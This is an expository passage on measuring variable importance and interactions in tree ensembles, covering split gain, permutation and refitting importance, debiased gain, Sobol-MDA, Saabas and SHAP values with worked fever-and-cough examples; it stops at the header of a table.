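# Measuring variable importance and interactions in tree ensembles, including Friedman's H-statistic

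## What do importance and interaction mean for a tree ensemble?

A tree ensemble is a statistical model that predicts an outcome by adding or averaging the predictions of many decision trees. Random forests and boosted trees are the two common kinds. Analysts use them mostly on tabular data, in which each row is a case (a patient, a house, a loan) and each column is a variable recorded for every case. Tree ensembles predict well but have too many trees for a person to read through, so statisticians have devised measures to summarise them. Some measure how much the model relies on each variable. Others, such as the H-statistic that Friedman and Popescu introduced in *Predictive Learning via Rule Ensembles* (2008), measure how much variables act jointly.

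Boosted trees did very well in the prediction contests of the 2010s. Chen and Guestrin (2016), who introduced the boosting program XGBoost, reported that 17 of the 29 winning solutions the competition site Kaggle published on its blog in 2015 used it. More recently, tabular foundation models (neural networks pretrained on other tables) were competitive or better on datasets of up to 100,000 rows in *Beyond IID* (2026), a benchmark study of 11 models and 142 datasets. Tree ensembles and conventional neural networks still led on larger tables and on grouped data, where a model has to predict for groups, such as hospitals or customers, that were missing from its training data.

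### From one tree to hundreds

A decision tree predicts by sorting cases through a series of splits. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) gives an example small enough to check by hand. Its Model A predicts a patient's disease risk score from two yes-or-no variables, fever and cough. The tree splits first on fever and then, on each side, on cough, which gives four end points, or leaves. The leaf for patients with both symptoms has the value 80, and the other three have 0. The zeros are rounded from small values, which is why the tree also splits the patients without fever. The four combinations of symptoms are equally common, so the mean prediction is 20.

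Larger trees work the same way. As Friedman (2001), in *Greedy Function Approximation*, writes it, a tree with $J$ leaves cuts the space of possible variable values into regions $R_1, \dots, R_J$ that do not overlap, and attaches a constant $b_j$ to each:

$$h(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{J} b_j \, \mathbf{1}(x \in R_j)$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ equals 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise, so exactly one constant applies to each row. If the tree minimises squared error, that constant is the average outcome of the training rows in the row's region. To find the regions, the usual algorithm tries the possible cut points on every variable, keeps the split that lowers the training error most, and repeats the search on each side of the split. This procedure is greedy because it takes the best split at each step and never revisits an earlier one.

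A single tree is a fairly poor predictor. A random forest improves on it by combining many trees that make different mistakes. In *Random Forests*, Breiman (2001) used randomness in two ways to make the trees differ. Each tree grows on its own sample of the training rows, drawn with replacement, which leaves out about a third of them. Each split can use only a small random group of variables. The trees grow to full size, then vote on a class or average their numerical predictions. For numerical outcomes, Breiman proved that the forest's expected squared error is at most the average error of its trees multiplied by the correlation between their errors, provided the individual trees are right on average. On a letter-recognition dataset with 26 classes, his single trees misclassified an estimated 19.8% of cases and the forest 3.5%.

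Boosting grows its trees in sequence, and each new tree is fitted to correct the combined predictions of the earlier ones. Friedman's version for squared error starts by predicting the mean outcome. At each step, it fits a small tree to the residuals, which are the actual outcomes minus the current predictions, and adds that tree's predictions to the total. In practice it adds only a fraction of each tree's predictions, often a tenth. Chen and Guestrin say this shrinkage leaves room for later trees to improve the model.

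Two rounds on the fever data show how the procedure works and where it can get stuck. Suppose the true outcomes equal Model A's values, each new tree has a single split, and there is no shrinkage.

| Fever | Cough | Outcome | Start | After a split on fever | After a split on cough | Residual left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0 | 20 | 0 | −20 | 20 |
| no | yes | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 | −20 |
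| yes | no | 0 | 20 | 40 | 20 | −20 |
| yes | yes | 80 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 20 |

After two trees, the residuals average zero among patients with fever, without fever, with cough, and without cough. Adding more trees with one split each therefore doesn't improve the fit, even though every prediction is still wrong by 20. A tree with three leaves, which can split on fever and then on cough, would fit the same data perfectly in one step.

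Forests and boosted trees end up as the same kind of object. Friedman and Popescu write both as

$$F(x) = a_0 + \sum_{m=1}^{M} a_m f_m(x),$$

where $f_m$ is the $m$-th tree and $a_m$ its weight. In a forest that averages numbers, every weight is $1/M$. Whatever one wants to learn about the fitted model is therefore a question about the function $F$, and the order in which the trees arrived no longer matters.

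### Main effects, additivity and interaction

Friedman describes such a function by breaking it into pieces that involve one variable, then two, then three:

$$F(x) = \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{j,k} f_{jk}(x_j, x_k) + \sum_{j,k,l} f_{jkl}(x_j, x_k, x_l) + \cdots$$

The pieces $f_j$ are the main effects. Each depends on one variable, and together they form the closest approximation to $F$ that single-variable functions can give. A function made up only of main effects is additive. The remaining pieces are interactions between two or more variables. The two small trees in the table above capture the main effects: fever and cough each shift the prediction 20 points up or down from the mean. The remaining plus or minus 20 points is the interaction.

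Every tree ensemble is a sum of trees, but it is additive in the sense that rules out interactions only if it is also a sum of functions of one variable each. Friedman points out that tree size limits the interactions an ensemble can contain. A tree with $J$ leaves can combine at most $J - 1$ variables, and adding more trees of that size does not raise the limit, so an ensemble of two-leaf trees has no interactions however many trees it contains. He compared tree sizes on 100 randomly generated target functions. Two-leaf trees were best for eight of them, but on average their error was 23.2% above that of the best size for each target, compared with 2.4% for six-leaf trees.

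In Friedman and Popescu's definition, two variables interact if changing one changes $F$ by an amount that depends on the value of the other. *Feature Interaction*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's online book on interpretable machine learning, illustrates this with house prices. Suppose a model predicts 150,000 for a small house in a bad location, 250,000 for a big house there, 200,000 for a small house in a good location and 300,000 for a big one. Size adds 100,000 in either location, so the model is additive. If the last prediction were 400,000 instead, size would add 100,000 in the bad location and 200,000 in the good one, so size and location would interact.

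For two yes-or-no variables the test comes down to a single number, the difference between those two differences:

$$F(\text{both}) - F(\text{first only}) - F(\text{second only}) + F(\text{neither})$$

The interaction is zero when the function is additive. Lundberg and colleagues compare Model A with a second tree, Model B, which adds 10 points to Model A's output whenever the patient has a cough. Because cough has a larger effect in Model B, the tree-growing algorithm splits on it first.

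| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Fever and cough | 80 | 90 |
| Cough only | 0 | 10 |
| Fever only | 0 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Mean prediction | 20 | 25 |
| First split | fever | cough |

In Model A the interaction is 80 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 80. In Model B it is 90 − 10 − 0 + 0 = 80. The two trees differ in their first split, their mean and the effect of cough, but the interaction between fever and cough is the same in both, because the extra 10 points in Model B apply with or without fever and so belong entirely to the main effect of cough. A score for the absolute size of the interaction should therefore be the same for both models. A score for the interaction's share of the total variation can differ, because the total is larger in Model B.

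An interaction can also exist without any main effects. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two independent fair coins and an outcome that equals 1 when exactly one of them lands heads. Knowing how one coin landed doesn't help you predict the outcome, but the two together determine it. Here the test gives 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2.

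Whether two variables interact also depends on the scale of the prediction. Friedman's boosted classifier sums its trees on the log-odds scale, then converts the total to a probability. Because this conversion is nonlinear, a classifier that is additive in log-odds will generally have interactions on the probability scale. A claim that two variables interact is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the scale.

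### Why a printable model is still a black box

A programmer can print every split of a random forest, but the printout is hard to interpret. Model A's printout explains its predictions because each patient follows one path to one leaf. In an ensemble, the same patient goes through every tree, and the prediction is the sum or average of hundreds of leaf values, each with its own path. Friedman and Popescu's standard setting of 333 small trees produces about 2,000 rules. Breiman called a forest "impenetrable as far as simple interpretations of its mechanism go".

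A printout of the trees is hard to interpret because it is long and because the trees' effects can cancel. Suppose one tree predicts 80 for patients with both fever and cough, another predicts 80 for patients with fever but no cough, and each predicts 0 for everyone else. Both trees split on both variables, with an interaction of 80 in the first and −80 in the second. Their sum is 80 for anyone with fever, so the interactions cancel and the model does not depend on cough, though cough appears in both trees. Friedman and Popescu note that an ensemble can have an interaction between two variables only if some of its trees split on both. Finding such trees doesn't prove that the whole function has an interaction, so you have to examine the full sum.

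*What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this intuition by measuring how much computation it takes to explain one prediction. One problem it considers is checking whether the values of a few chosen variables are enough to fix the predicted class, whatever values the others take. For a single tree, an algorithm can check this in time that grows modestly with the tree's size. For an ensemble whose trees vote, the problem is coNP-complete, which means that a fast method for all cases almost certainly does not exist. The problem remains hard even if every tree has constant size, but many of the explanations the paper considers can be computed quickly when the ensemble has only a few trees.

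These are worst-case results, so a particular forest of 500 trees may be easy. They also concern the class that wins the vote, whereas a numerical prediction is a sum over the trees. Some types of explanation can be computed for each tree and added to explain that sum.

In a stricter sense, a "black box" is a model whose internals are hidden from the user, as when a bank or software vendor supplies predictions but not the trees. Friedman and Popescu note that their approach to interactions needs only the value of $F$ at chosen inputs, so it applies to such models too.

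### Three things "importance" can mean

Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, distinguish three things that "cough is an important variable in Model B" could mean. They credit the distinction to Jiang and Owen.

Calling cough important could mean that it affects the model's predictions. This claim is only about the fitted model, so you can check it without knowing any patient's outcome. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) makes each meaning of importance precise by stating when a variable does not matter. In this sense, a variable is irrelevant if some function of the other variables gives the same predictions as the model everywhere.

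It could also mean that cough lowers the error, which can only be measured with actual outcomes. A feature can have more influence on predictions without making them more accurate. If patients' true risk followed Model A, Model B's extra 10 points for cough would give cough more influence than it has in Model A, but they would also make half of Model B's predictions worse and raise the mean squared error from 0 to 50.

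Even "lowers the error" is ambiguous. Ewald and colleagues describe a doctor with several biomarker measurements who may want to know which biomarkers are associated with the disease, or whether one test is still necessary given all the others. A noisy copy of a useful biomarker is associated with the disease but unnecessary once the original is measured. Each of the two coins above is unassociated with the outcome on its own but necessary given the other.

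Third, importance can be causal, meaning that intervening to change the variable would change the outcome. Zhao and Hastie retell a case from Caruana and colleagues, who built models to predict which pneumonia patients would die. One algorithm produced a rule that patients with asthma were less likely to die. The pattern was real, but it arose because hospital policy sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where they received better treatment. Asthma therefore helped predict survival even though it did not protect patients, and a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have put its asthmatic patients at risk.

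Importance measures do not all define importance in the same way. Ewald and colleagues trained one random forest on 731 days of bicycle-rental records and found that two common measures ranked its leading variables differently. Raskutti and colleagues conclude that analysts should not substitute one measure for another, or benchmark them against each other, unless the measures share a definition of irrelevance.

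Interactions raise the same difficulty. The value of 80 in Models A and B describes two fitted functions and may not hold for patients. Friedman and Popescu, whose statistic is also computed from the fitted model, warn that even a highly accurate model can contain substantial interactions that are absent from the true relationship.

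## How much does the whole ensemble rely on each variable?

There are two ways to score a variable's importance to a whole tree ensemble. One adds up how much the variable's splits improved the fit during training. The other disables or removes the variable and measures how much worse the predictions become. Applying both to Models A and B shows where the two methods disagree.

### Split gain and split count

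Split gain credits each split to the variable it uses. Suppose a node $t$ of a tree holds $n_t$ of the $n$ training rows. Let $I(t)$ be the variance of their outcomes, which is also the mean squared error from predicting the average outcome for all of them. A split sends the rows to a left node $t_L$ and a right node $t_R$. The gain of variable $j$ in tree $T$ is

$$\text{Gain}_j(T) = \sum_{t \text{ splits on } j} \frac{n_t}{n}\left[I(t) - \frac{n_L}{n_t}\, I(t_L) - \frac{n_R}{n_t}\, I(t_R)\right]$$

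A forest's score is the average over its trees. For classification, programs usually replace the variance with the Gini index, $1 - \sum_k p_k^2$, where $p_k$ is the share of the node's rows in class $k$, so people also call gain "Gini importance" or "mean decrease in impurity". The tree-growing algorithm already computes these quantities to choose its splits, so gain takes almost no extra computation and needs no data after training. Zhou and Hooker (2019), in *Unbiased Measurement of Feature Importance in Tree-Based Methods*, note that gain is the default score for nearly every tree model in scikit-learn, the Python machine-learning library.

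For Models A and B, Lundberg and colleagues assume that equal numbers of patients reach each leaf and that every patient's outcome equals the leaf's value. Model A's outcomes are then 0, 0, 0 and 80, with a variance of 1200. The split on fever leaves a variance of 0 among patients without fever and 1600 among those with it, or 800 on average, so fever's gain is 400. The split on cough removes the remaining variance, so cough's gain is 800.

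Model B's outcomes are 0, 0, 10 and 90, with a variance of 1425. Its first split, on cough, also leaves an average variance of 800, so cough's gain is 625. The split on fever then removes the remaining 800. Cough's gain has fallen from 800 to 625 and fever's has doubled from 400 to 800, although the only change was to make the predictions depend more on cough.

The order of the splits explains this. Model A's variance of 1200 consists of 400 for the main effect of fever, 400 for the main effect of cough and 400 for their interaction. The first split in the tree can capture only a main effect, because the other variable has not yet separated the patients. Splitting on the second variable captures that variable's main effect and the whole interaction. In Model A, cough comes second, so its gain includes both. In Model B, cough has a larger main effect, at 625, but it comes first, so the interaction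 counts toward fever's gain instead. If Model B's tree had split on fever first, the gains would have been 400 for fever and 1025 for cough.

Lundberg and colleagues call an importance measure inconsistent if a variable's score can fall when the model relies on it more. A forest reduces this problem because its trees split on variables in different orders, which spreads the credit for an interaction across the variables involved. Some of the problem remains because the greedy search still tends to split first on the variable with the larger main effect.

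Split count is cruder. It is the number of splits in the ensemble that use the variable:

$$\text{Count}_j = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \#\{\text{splits on } j \text{ in tree } m\}$$

You can calculate split counts from just a printout of the trees. They have the same defect as gain, since cough has two splits and fever one in Model A, and these counts are reversed in Model B. They also weight all splits equally. In Model A, one of cough's two splits separates two groups of patients whose risks both round to 0, and it counts as much as the split that separates risks of 0 and 80.

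### Shuffling a variable

Permutation importance avoids the order of splits by ignoring the trees. You shuffle one variable's values among the rows, ask the model for new predictions and measure how much the error rises:

$$\text{PI}_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[L\big(y_i, F(x_i^{\pi,j})\big) - L\big(y_i, F(x_i)\big)\right]$$

Here $x_i^{\pi,j}$ is row $i$ with a shuffled value of variable $j$, and $L$ is a measure of error such as the squared difference. The calculation needs only rows with known outcomes and the ability to query the model, so it works for any model, even one whose internals are hidden. Because each shuffle is random, analysts usually average the results of several.

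In Model A, shuffling fever gives half the patients the wrong value. A wrong value changes the prediction by 80 points, but only for the half who have a cough. The expected rise in squared error is therefore ½ × ½ × 6400 = 1600. The same calculation gives 1600 for cough. In Model B, fever again scores 1600. A wrong cough value now changes the prediction by 10 points for a patient without fever and 90 for a patient with it, so the average squared change is 4100, and half of that is 2050. Only cough's score rises, which matches the change from Model A to Model B.

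These scores do not divide up a total. In Model A they add to 3200, although the variance of the outcomes is only 1200, because the interaction counts toward both variables' scores and shuffling doubles each score. Each variable scores 1600, which is twice the sum of 400 for its main effect and 400 for the interaction. The doubling occurs because shuffling replaces one random draw with another, and the expected squared difference between two independent draws is twice the variance. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, prove the same for a linear model, where a variable's expected score, summed over rows, is $2\hat\beta_j^2\sum_i (x_{ij}-\bar x_j)^2$, with $\hat\beta_j$ its fitted coefficient.

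A high permutation score can also reflect a mistake in the model. If patients' true risk followed Model A, shuffling cough would raise Model B's error by 1800 and Model A's by 1600, so cough would score higher in the less accurate model.

If the rows come from the training data, the score also includes whatever noise the model has memorised, so held-out rows are the safer choice. Breiman's version for random forests finds them inside the forest. The rows that a tree left out of its training sample, called its out-of-bag rows, serve as that tree's own test set. With $O_m$ for the out-of-bag rows of tree $f_m$, the score for squared error is

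$$\text{PI}_j^{\text{OOB}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{1}{|O_m|}\sum_{i \in O_m}\left[\big(y_i - f_m(x_i^{\pi,j})\big)^2 - \big(y_i - f_m(x_i)\big)^2\right]$$

This formula requires the individual trees and a record of which rows each one was trained on. It also measures the error of single trees, which is much larger than the forest's.

Bénard, Da Veiga and Scornet (2021), in *MDA for random forests*, read the code of four packages, each with roughly half a million users in 2020, and found three different definitions of MDA. scikit-learn shuffles a separate test set and uses the whole forest's predictions. The R package ranger follows Breiman. randomForestSRC offers both of these and a third, which scores the whole forest but uses for each row only the trees that did not train on it. The randomForest package follows Breiman and then divides by the standard deviation of the error differences.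 Bénard and colleagues question that step because the standard deviation is near zero for an irrelevant variable, so dividing by it can raise the variable's score.

### Removing a variable and refitting

The most direct test is to train a second model without the variable:

$$\text{Refit}_j = \text{Err}\big(F^{(-j)}\big) - \text{Err}(F)$$

$F^{(-j)}$ is the model trained without variable $j$, and both errors come from held-out rows. Hooker and Mentch also describe a variant that shuffles the column before retraining, so that the new model is trained on the same number of columns as the old one. Both versions require the training data, the learning algorithm, and one extra training run per variable.

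Without cough, the best tree for Model A's patients predicts 0 for those without fever and 40 for those with it, with an error of 800. For Model B's patients, the best tree without cough predicts 5 for those without fever and 45 for those with it, with an error of 1025. Each error equals the gain cough gets when the tree splits on it last, and is half of cough's permutation score.

| Measure | A: fever | A: cough | B: fever | B: cough | What it needs |
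|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split gain | 400 | 800 | 800 | 625 | Stored trees |
| Split count | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | Stored trees |
| Permutation | 1600 | 1600 | 1600 | 2050 | Predictions, rows with outcomes |
| Refitting | 800 | 800 | 800 | 1025 | Training data, learning algorithm |

The simple ratio between permutation and refitting importance holds because fever and cough are independent in these examples. If two columns carried the same information, a model refitted without one would use the other, so both would have refitting importance near zero, but shuffling one could still greatly increase the original model's error. Refitting measures how well the learning algorithm can do without a variable, which gives little information about how the original fitted model uses it.

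### Why gain rewards noise

On real data, gain has a problem that Models A and B are too clean to show. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007), in *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*, simulated 120 rows with a coin-flip outcome and five variables unrelated to it. One variable was continuous and the others had 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. A fair measure would have scored all five alike, but over 1,000 runs gain was much higher for the continuous variable and those with many categories. In a second simulation, the outcome had a probability of 0.3 in one category of the two-category variable and 0.7 in the other. That variable's average gain barely changed, and gain failed to identify it as the one that mattered.

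The main cause is the number of possible splits. A variable with $k$ unordered categories has $2^{k-1}-1$ of them, which is 1 for two categories, 7 for four and 524,287 for twenty. A continuous variable with 120 distinct values has 119. The tree keeps the best split it finds, so a variable with more possible splits is more likely to produce a good one by luck, as when someone runs many statistical tests and reports the best result. Strobl and colleagues found a second cause in Breiman's sampling with replacement, which duplicates some rows and leaves out others. This exaggerates chance associations, especially for variables with many categories.

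Permutation importance did better. Its average for the irrelevant variables was close to zero, as it should be, but it varied most for the variable with 20 categories, so that variable could rank first in any single run. When the outcome's probability was 0.45 in one category of the informative variable and 0.55 in the other, Breiman's version ranked that variable first in 19.4% of runs, which is no better than picking one of the five variables at random. With probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, it did so in 92.8% of runs.

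Strobl and colleagues recommend a different kind of forest, which chooses the splitting variable by the p-value of an independence test and samples without replacement. The p-value accounts for the number of categories. This forest succeeded in 37.0% and 99.4% of runs in the same two settings. It takes more computation because every split requires tests.

Li and Melikechi (2026) proved in *Just add noise* that the bias does not go away with more data. If no variable is related to the outcome, the probability that a tree's first split uses a continuous variable tends to 1 as the number of rows grows. They also give an example with real effects, where the outcome is the sum of a continuous variable, a two-valued variable and random noise, each with variance 1. If the tree grows until its leaves are pure, the gains must add up to the total variance of 3. The two-valued variable can be split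 only once on any path, so its gain is limited to its own variance of 1. All later splits use the continuous variable, whose gain includes both its own variance and that of the noise. The continuous variable's share of the gain therefore tends to 2/3 and the two-valued variable's to 1/3, although the two matter equally.

Deep trees make this worse. A split never increases training error, so every extra split on an irrelevant variable adds to its score. Li, Wang and colleagues (2019) showed in *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests* that the expected total gain of all irrelevant variables is at most a constant times $d\log(np)/m$, where $d$ is the depth of the trees, $n$ the number of training rows, $p$ the number of variables and $m$ the smallest number of rows allowed in a leaf. The proof assumes the irrelevant variables are independent of the relevant ones. Breiman's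 forests grow trees to full depth, with very small leaves, so they are close to the worst case.

### Measuring gain on held-out rows

Li and colleagues' repair starts from another way to write gain. As a row moves down a tree, each split changes the average outcome of the node it is in. Let $f_j(x)$ be the sum of those changes at splits on variable $j$. For one tree,

$$\text{Gain}_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f_j(x_i)\, y_i$$

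In Model A, the split on fever moves patients from an average of 20 to either 0 or 40, so $f$ is −20 or +20. Only the patient with both symptoms has a nonzero outcome, 80, so the sum gives 20 × 80 / 4 = 400, the same gain as before. The formula is biased because the same rows determine $f_j$ and then test it. Li and colleagues instead compute the sum over each tree's out-of-bag rows. If the variable is irrelevant, the changes in $f_j$ come from chance patterns in the training rows and should not be related to new outcomes.

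Recomputing the variance reductions with out-of-bag rows does not work, because each node's variance is measured around its own new average, so the reductions still cannot be negative. Li and colleagues compared the methods on 1,000 simulated rows with 50 variables, of which the five relevant ones had few distinct values. They scored each method by the chance that a relevant variable outranked an irrelevant one, so 0.5 is guessing. For classification with fully grown trees, ordinary gain scored 0.12, gain recomputed on out-of-bag rows 0.18, permutation importance 0.49 and their corrected gain 0.76. Permutation importance did poorly because the forest itself was inaccurate, so shuffling a variable could not reduce its accuracy much. In the regression version, where noise had 100 times the variance of the signal, even corrected gain scored only 0.52.

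For regression, Zhou and Hooker's correction adds the drop in training error at each split to the drop in held-out error, using the training averages as predictions for both. If the variable is irrelevant, the split on average lowers training error by as much as it raises held-out error, so the expected sum is zero. Apart from how the nodes are weighted, the sum is twice Li and colleagues' formula, though Zhou and Hooker object that the earlier method reduces the bias but isn't guaranteed to remove it.

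In their hardest test, one two-valued variable was informative and nine others were noise. With trees ten levels deep, ordinary gain ranked the informative variable last in all 100 repetitions, while held-out gain gave it an average rank of 1.55 for regression and 1.69 for classification. When they added a column of random numbers to US census data on income, ordinary gain ranked it third of 14 variables, but its held-out gain was close to zero.

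Other corrections leave the training rows in place. One approach adds shuffled copies of the variables, measures how much gain the copies get by chance and subtracts it. *The revival of the Gini importance?* (Nembrini, König and Wright, 2018) presents a fast version for classification, regression and survival forests, which the ranger package includes. Li and Melikechi propose a simpler correction that adds a tiny random number to every categorical value before training. A two-valued variable then has as many possible splits as a continuous one, but the gap between its two values is still large enough to recover the original. In their three-part example, both variables' shares of the gain then tend to 1/2, so the gain from noise remains but is divided equally between them.

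In simulations with 25 continuous and 25 two-valued variables, the trick raised the chance that a random forest ranked a relevant variable above an irrelevant one from 0.80 to 0.94 when the variables were independent and their effects linear. For XGBoost, that chance barely changed, going from 0.86 to 0.84. The trick did help XGBoost when Li and Melikechi passed the importance scores to a procedure that selects variables while limiting the share of irrelevant ones among them. Ordinary XGBoost tended to select more irrelevant variables than the target allowed, whereas XGBoost with the added noise kept to the target and performed best overall. In data on 306 bladder cancer patients, the cancer's stage, an established predictor of survival, had a median rank among 425 variables of 36 with ordinary gain and 1 with the added noise, over 50 runs. Across 51 other datasets, the noise left prediction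 error essentially unchanged.

The theory behind corrected gain proves that irrelevant variables score zero on average. Vuk, Ihlo and Behr (2026) point out in *Provable Recovery of Locally Important Signed Features and Interactions from Random Forest* that it does not guarantee a high score for a relevant variable.

*Local MDI+* (Liang, Rewolinski and colleagues, 2025) builds on the fact that a tree is equivalent to a linear regression. Each split becomes a column with one value for rows that go left, another for rows that go right and 0 for rows that never reach it. An ordinary regression of the outcome on these columns reproduces the tree's predictions. If you keep only the columns from splits on variable $j$, the regression's R², the share of variance it explains, is proportional to the variable's gain. MDI+, a method from 2023, adds out-of-bag rows to this regression, includes the variable's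 raw values as a column so that a smooth trend doesn't have to be built from steps, and shrinks the coefficients to limit overfitting.

Local MDI+ uses the same regression to score variables for a single row, multiplying each variable's column values by their coefficients and adding up the results. *From global to local MDI variable importances for random forests* (2021) had split ordinary gain among the training rows, so its scores had the same biases as gain. Liang and colleagues tested both methods on 12 datasets, along with SHAP values and LIME, which fits a simple model to perturbed copies of a row. For each row they kept each method's top 10% of variables, replaced the others with their averages, retrained a forest and measured its accuracy on untouched test data. Local MDI+ ranked 1.25 on average among the four methods, against 2.17 for LIME, 2.83 for SHAP values and 3.75 for the earlier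 local gain. When they added the components of Local MDI+ one at a time, using out-of-bag rows alone improved its rank from 2.50 to 1.67.

A method does well on that test if it finds variables that carry information about the outcome. The refitted regression can give different predictions from the forest, so a Local MDI+ score is weaker evidence about why the forest itself made a prediction.

### What permutation importance converges to

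Permutation importance has had a better reputation than gain, but for a long time nobody knew what quantity Breiman's version estimates. Bénard and colleagues worked out its limit as the number of training rows grows. They compared it with the total Sobol index, a standard measure from the study of uncertainty in engineering models. If $m(X)$ is the true relationship and $X^{(-j)}$ stands for all variables except $j$, the index is

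$$ST_j = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\text{Var}\big(m(X) \mid X^{(-j)}\big)\big]}{\text{Var}(Y)}$$

Refitting the model without a variable estimates the share of the outcome's variance that you can no longer explain. For cough, that share is 800/1200, or 0.67, in Model A and 1025/1425, or 0.72, in Model B.

Breiman's score, like scikit-learn's, converges to a sum of three terms:

$$\text{Var}(Y)\,ST_j + \text{Var}(Y)\,ST_j^{\text{mg}} + R_j$$

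The middle term contains the same index, calculated as if variable $j$ were independent of the others. $R_j$ measures how far shuffling shifts the average prediction at given values of the other variables. If the variables are independent, the first two terms are equal and $R_j$ is zero, so the score is twice the intended quantity, as in Models A and B. If they are correlated, more data will not bring the score to the intended quantity. The version in randomForestSRC that scores the whole forest drops the middle term but keeps $R_j$.

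Bénard and colleagues' replacement, Sobol-MDA, makes each tree behave as if it had never seen the variable. When a row meets a split on variable $j$, it goes down both branches, so it can end up in several leaves at once. Its prediction is the average outcome of the training rows that land in exactly the same set of leaves. In Model B, ignoring cough sends every patient down both sides of the first split, after which the splits on fever sort them into two groups, with averages of 5 and 45. These are the predictions that a tree refitted without cough would make. The score compares the out-of-bag errors of the altered forest, $F^{(-j)}_{\text{OOB}}$, and the original:

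$$\text{S-MDA}_j = \frac{1}{\text{Var}(Y)}\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\big(y_i - F^{(-j)}_{\text{OOB}}(x_i)\big)^2 - \big(y_i - F_{\text{OOB}}(x_i)\big)^2\right]$$

Computing the score requires the trees and the training data but no retraining. The total computing time grows in proportion to the number of variables, whereas the time for refitting grows with the square of that number. Bénard and colleagues proved that the score converges to the total Sobol index for forests with slightly modified splitting rules.

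They first tested Sobol-MDA with a forest of 300 trees on 3,000 rows and five variables. In the outcome, one pair of variables interacts when a third is positive, and another pair interacts when it is negative. The correlation was 0.9 within the first pair and 0.6 within the second. The true index was 0.07 for each variable in the first pair and 0.10 for each in the second. Sobol-MDA ranked the pairs correctly, with estimates of 0.05 and 0.08. Breiman's score, halved and divided by the variance to make it comparable, reversed the order, with 0.24 for the first pair and about 0.10 for the second.

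A harder test had 200 variables in five groups of 40, with correlations of 0.8 inside each group. Only one variable per group affected the outcome. With 1,000 rows, Sobol-MDA ranked those five highest in 90% of runs, the whole-forest permutation score did so in 33%, and Breiman's version never did. The effects were additive, so the permutation scores have suitable large-sample limits, but with so few rows they gave high scores to variables correlated with the strongest one. A published refitting method also failed in every run, although it targets the total Sobol index. Bénard and colleagues attribute this to its splitting the data into several parts, which makes its estimates noisy.

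They also used the scores to repeatedly drop the weakest variable from two real datasets, and the forests stayed more accurate with Sobol-MDA, which is designed for this task, than with the alternatives. Sobol-MDA gives low scores to two influential variables that duplicate each other, because either one can be removed with little loss of accuracy. Someone who wants a short list of variables for prediction can safely drop one, but a biologist looking for every gene connected with a disease would want to keep both.

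## How is a single prediction divided among the variables?

Local measures divide a single prediction among the variables. For example, Model A predicts a risk of 80 for a patient with fever and cough, while its average prediction is 20. A local measure assigns each variable a share of the 60-point difference. Gain and permutation importance can't explain this difference because they score each variable across a whole dataset.

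### Crediting rules and paths

Friedman and Popescu proposed a local measure for their rule ensembles. They turn every node of every tree into a rule, such as "fever and cough", which equals 1 for rows that reach the node and 0 for the others. A penalised linear regression then gives each rule a coefficient and sets most of the coefficients to zero. If rule $r_k$ has coefficient $a_k$ and holds for a share $s_k$ of the training rows, its importance for row $x$ is

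$$I_k(x) = |a_k| \cdot |r_k(x) - s_k|$$

A rule's importance for a single prediction is how far the prediction would move if you dropped the rule and adjusted the intercept to compensate. A rule that seldom holds therefore matters most for the rows where it does hold. To score a variable, Friedman and Popescu divide each rule's importance equally among the variables that define it, then add up each variable's shares.

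Model A is equivalent to one rule that adds 80 points when a patient has both fever and cough, as a quarter of patients do. For one of those patients, the rule's importance is 80 × (1 − 0.25) = 60, which is split equally between fever and cough, so each scores 30. Model B also has a second rule that adds 10 points for any patient with a cough. This raises cough's score by 5, to 35.

These scores have no sign. For a patient with fever but no cough, the rule's importance is 80 × 0.25 = 20, and both variables score 10, although the missing cough keeps the risk low. The scores also depend on which rules the regression chooses. You could write Model A as 80 points for fever minus 80 points for fever without cough, and the first patient's scores would then be 50 for fever and 10 for cough. The penalty favours the single rule here because its coefficients have a smaller absolute total, but thousands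 of overlapping rules offer many combinations that fit almost equally well.

Saabas proposed a heuristic that works directly on the original trees. It follows the patient down the tree and credits each split's variable with the change in the average prediction. In Model A, the average goes from 20 to 40 at the split on fever and then to 80 at the split on cough, so fever gets 20 and cough gets 40. Li and colleagues used the same changes along the path to correct gain.

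Model B splits on cough first. The average rises from 25 to 50 after that split and to 90 after the split on fever, so cough gets 25 and fever gets 40. Cough's credit has fallen from 40 to 25 even though the model now relies on it more. Gain has the same defect for the whole dataset.

Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, traced the problem to the depth of the splits. Suppose a tree predicts 80 for patients with three symptoms and 0 for everyone else, and half of patients have each symptom, independently of the others. For a patient with all three, the average prediction rises along the path from 10 to 20, 40 and 80, so the symptoms get credits of 10, 20 and 40 even though they play identical roles.

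### Averaging over every order

Saabas values depend on the order in which the tree uses the variables. SHAP values remove that dependence by averaging over all possible orders. They apply the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide a payoff among cooperating players. Here the players are the variables, and the payoff $v(S)$ is the expected prediction for this patient when you know only the values of the variables in $S$.

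| Known about the patient | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 25 |
| Fever | 40 | 45 |
| Cough | 40 | 50 |
| Fever and cough | 80 | 90 |

In Model A, learning about fever first raises the expected prediction by 20, and learning about cough then raises it by 40. In the opposite order, cough adds 20 and fever adds 40, so each variable averages 30. In Model B, fever adds 20 if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, so it still averages 30. Cough adds 25 or 45, so it averages 35.

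| Credit for the patient with both symptoms | A: fever | A: cough | B: fever | B: cough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
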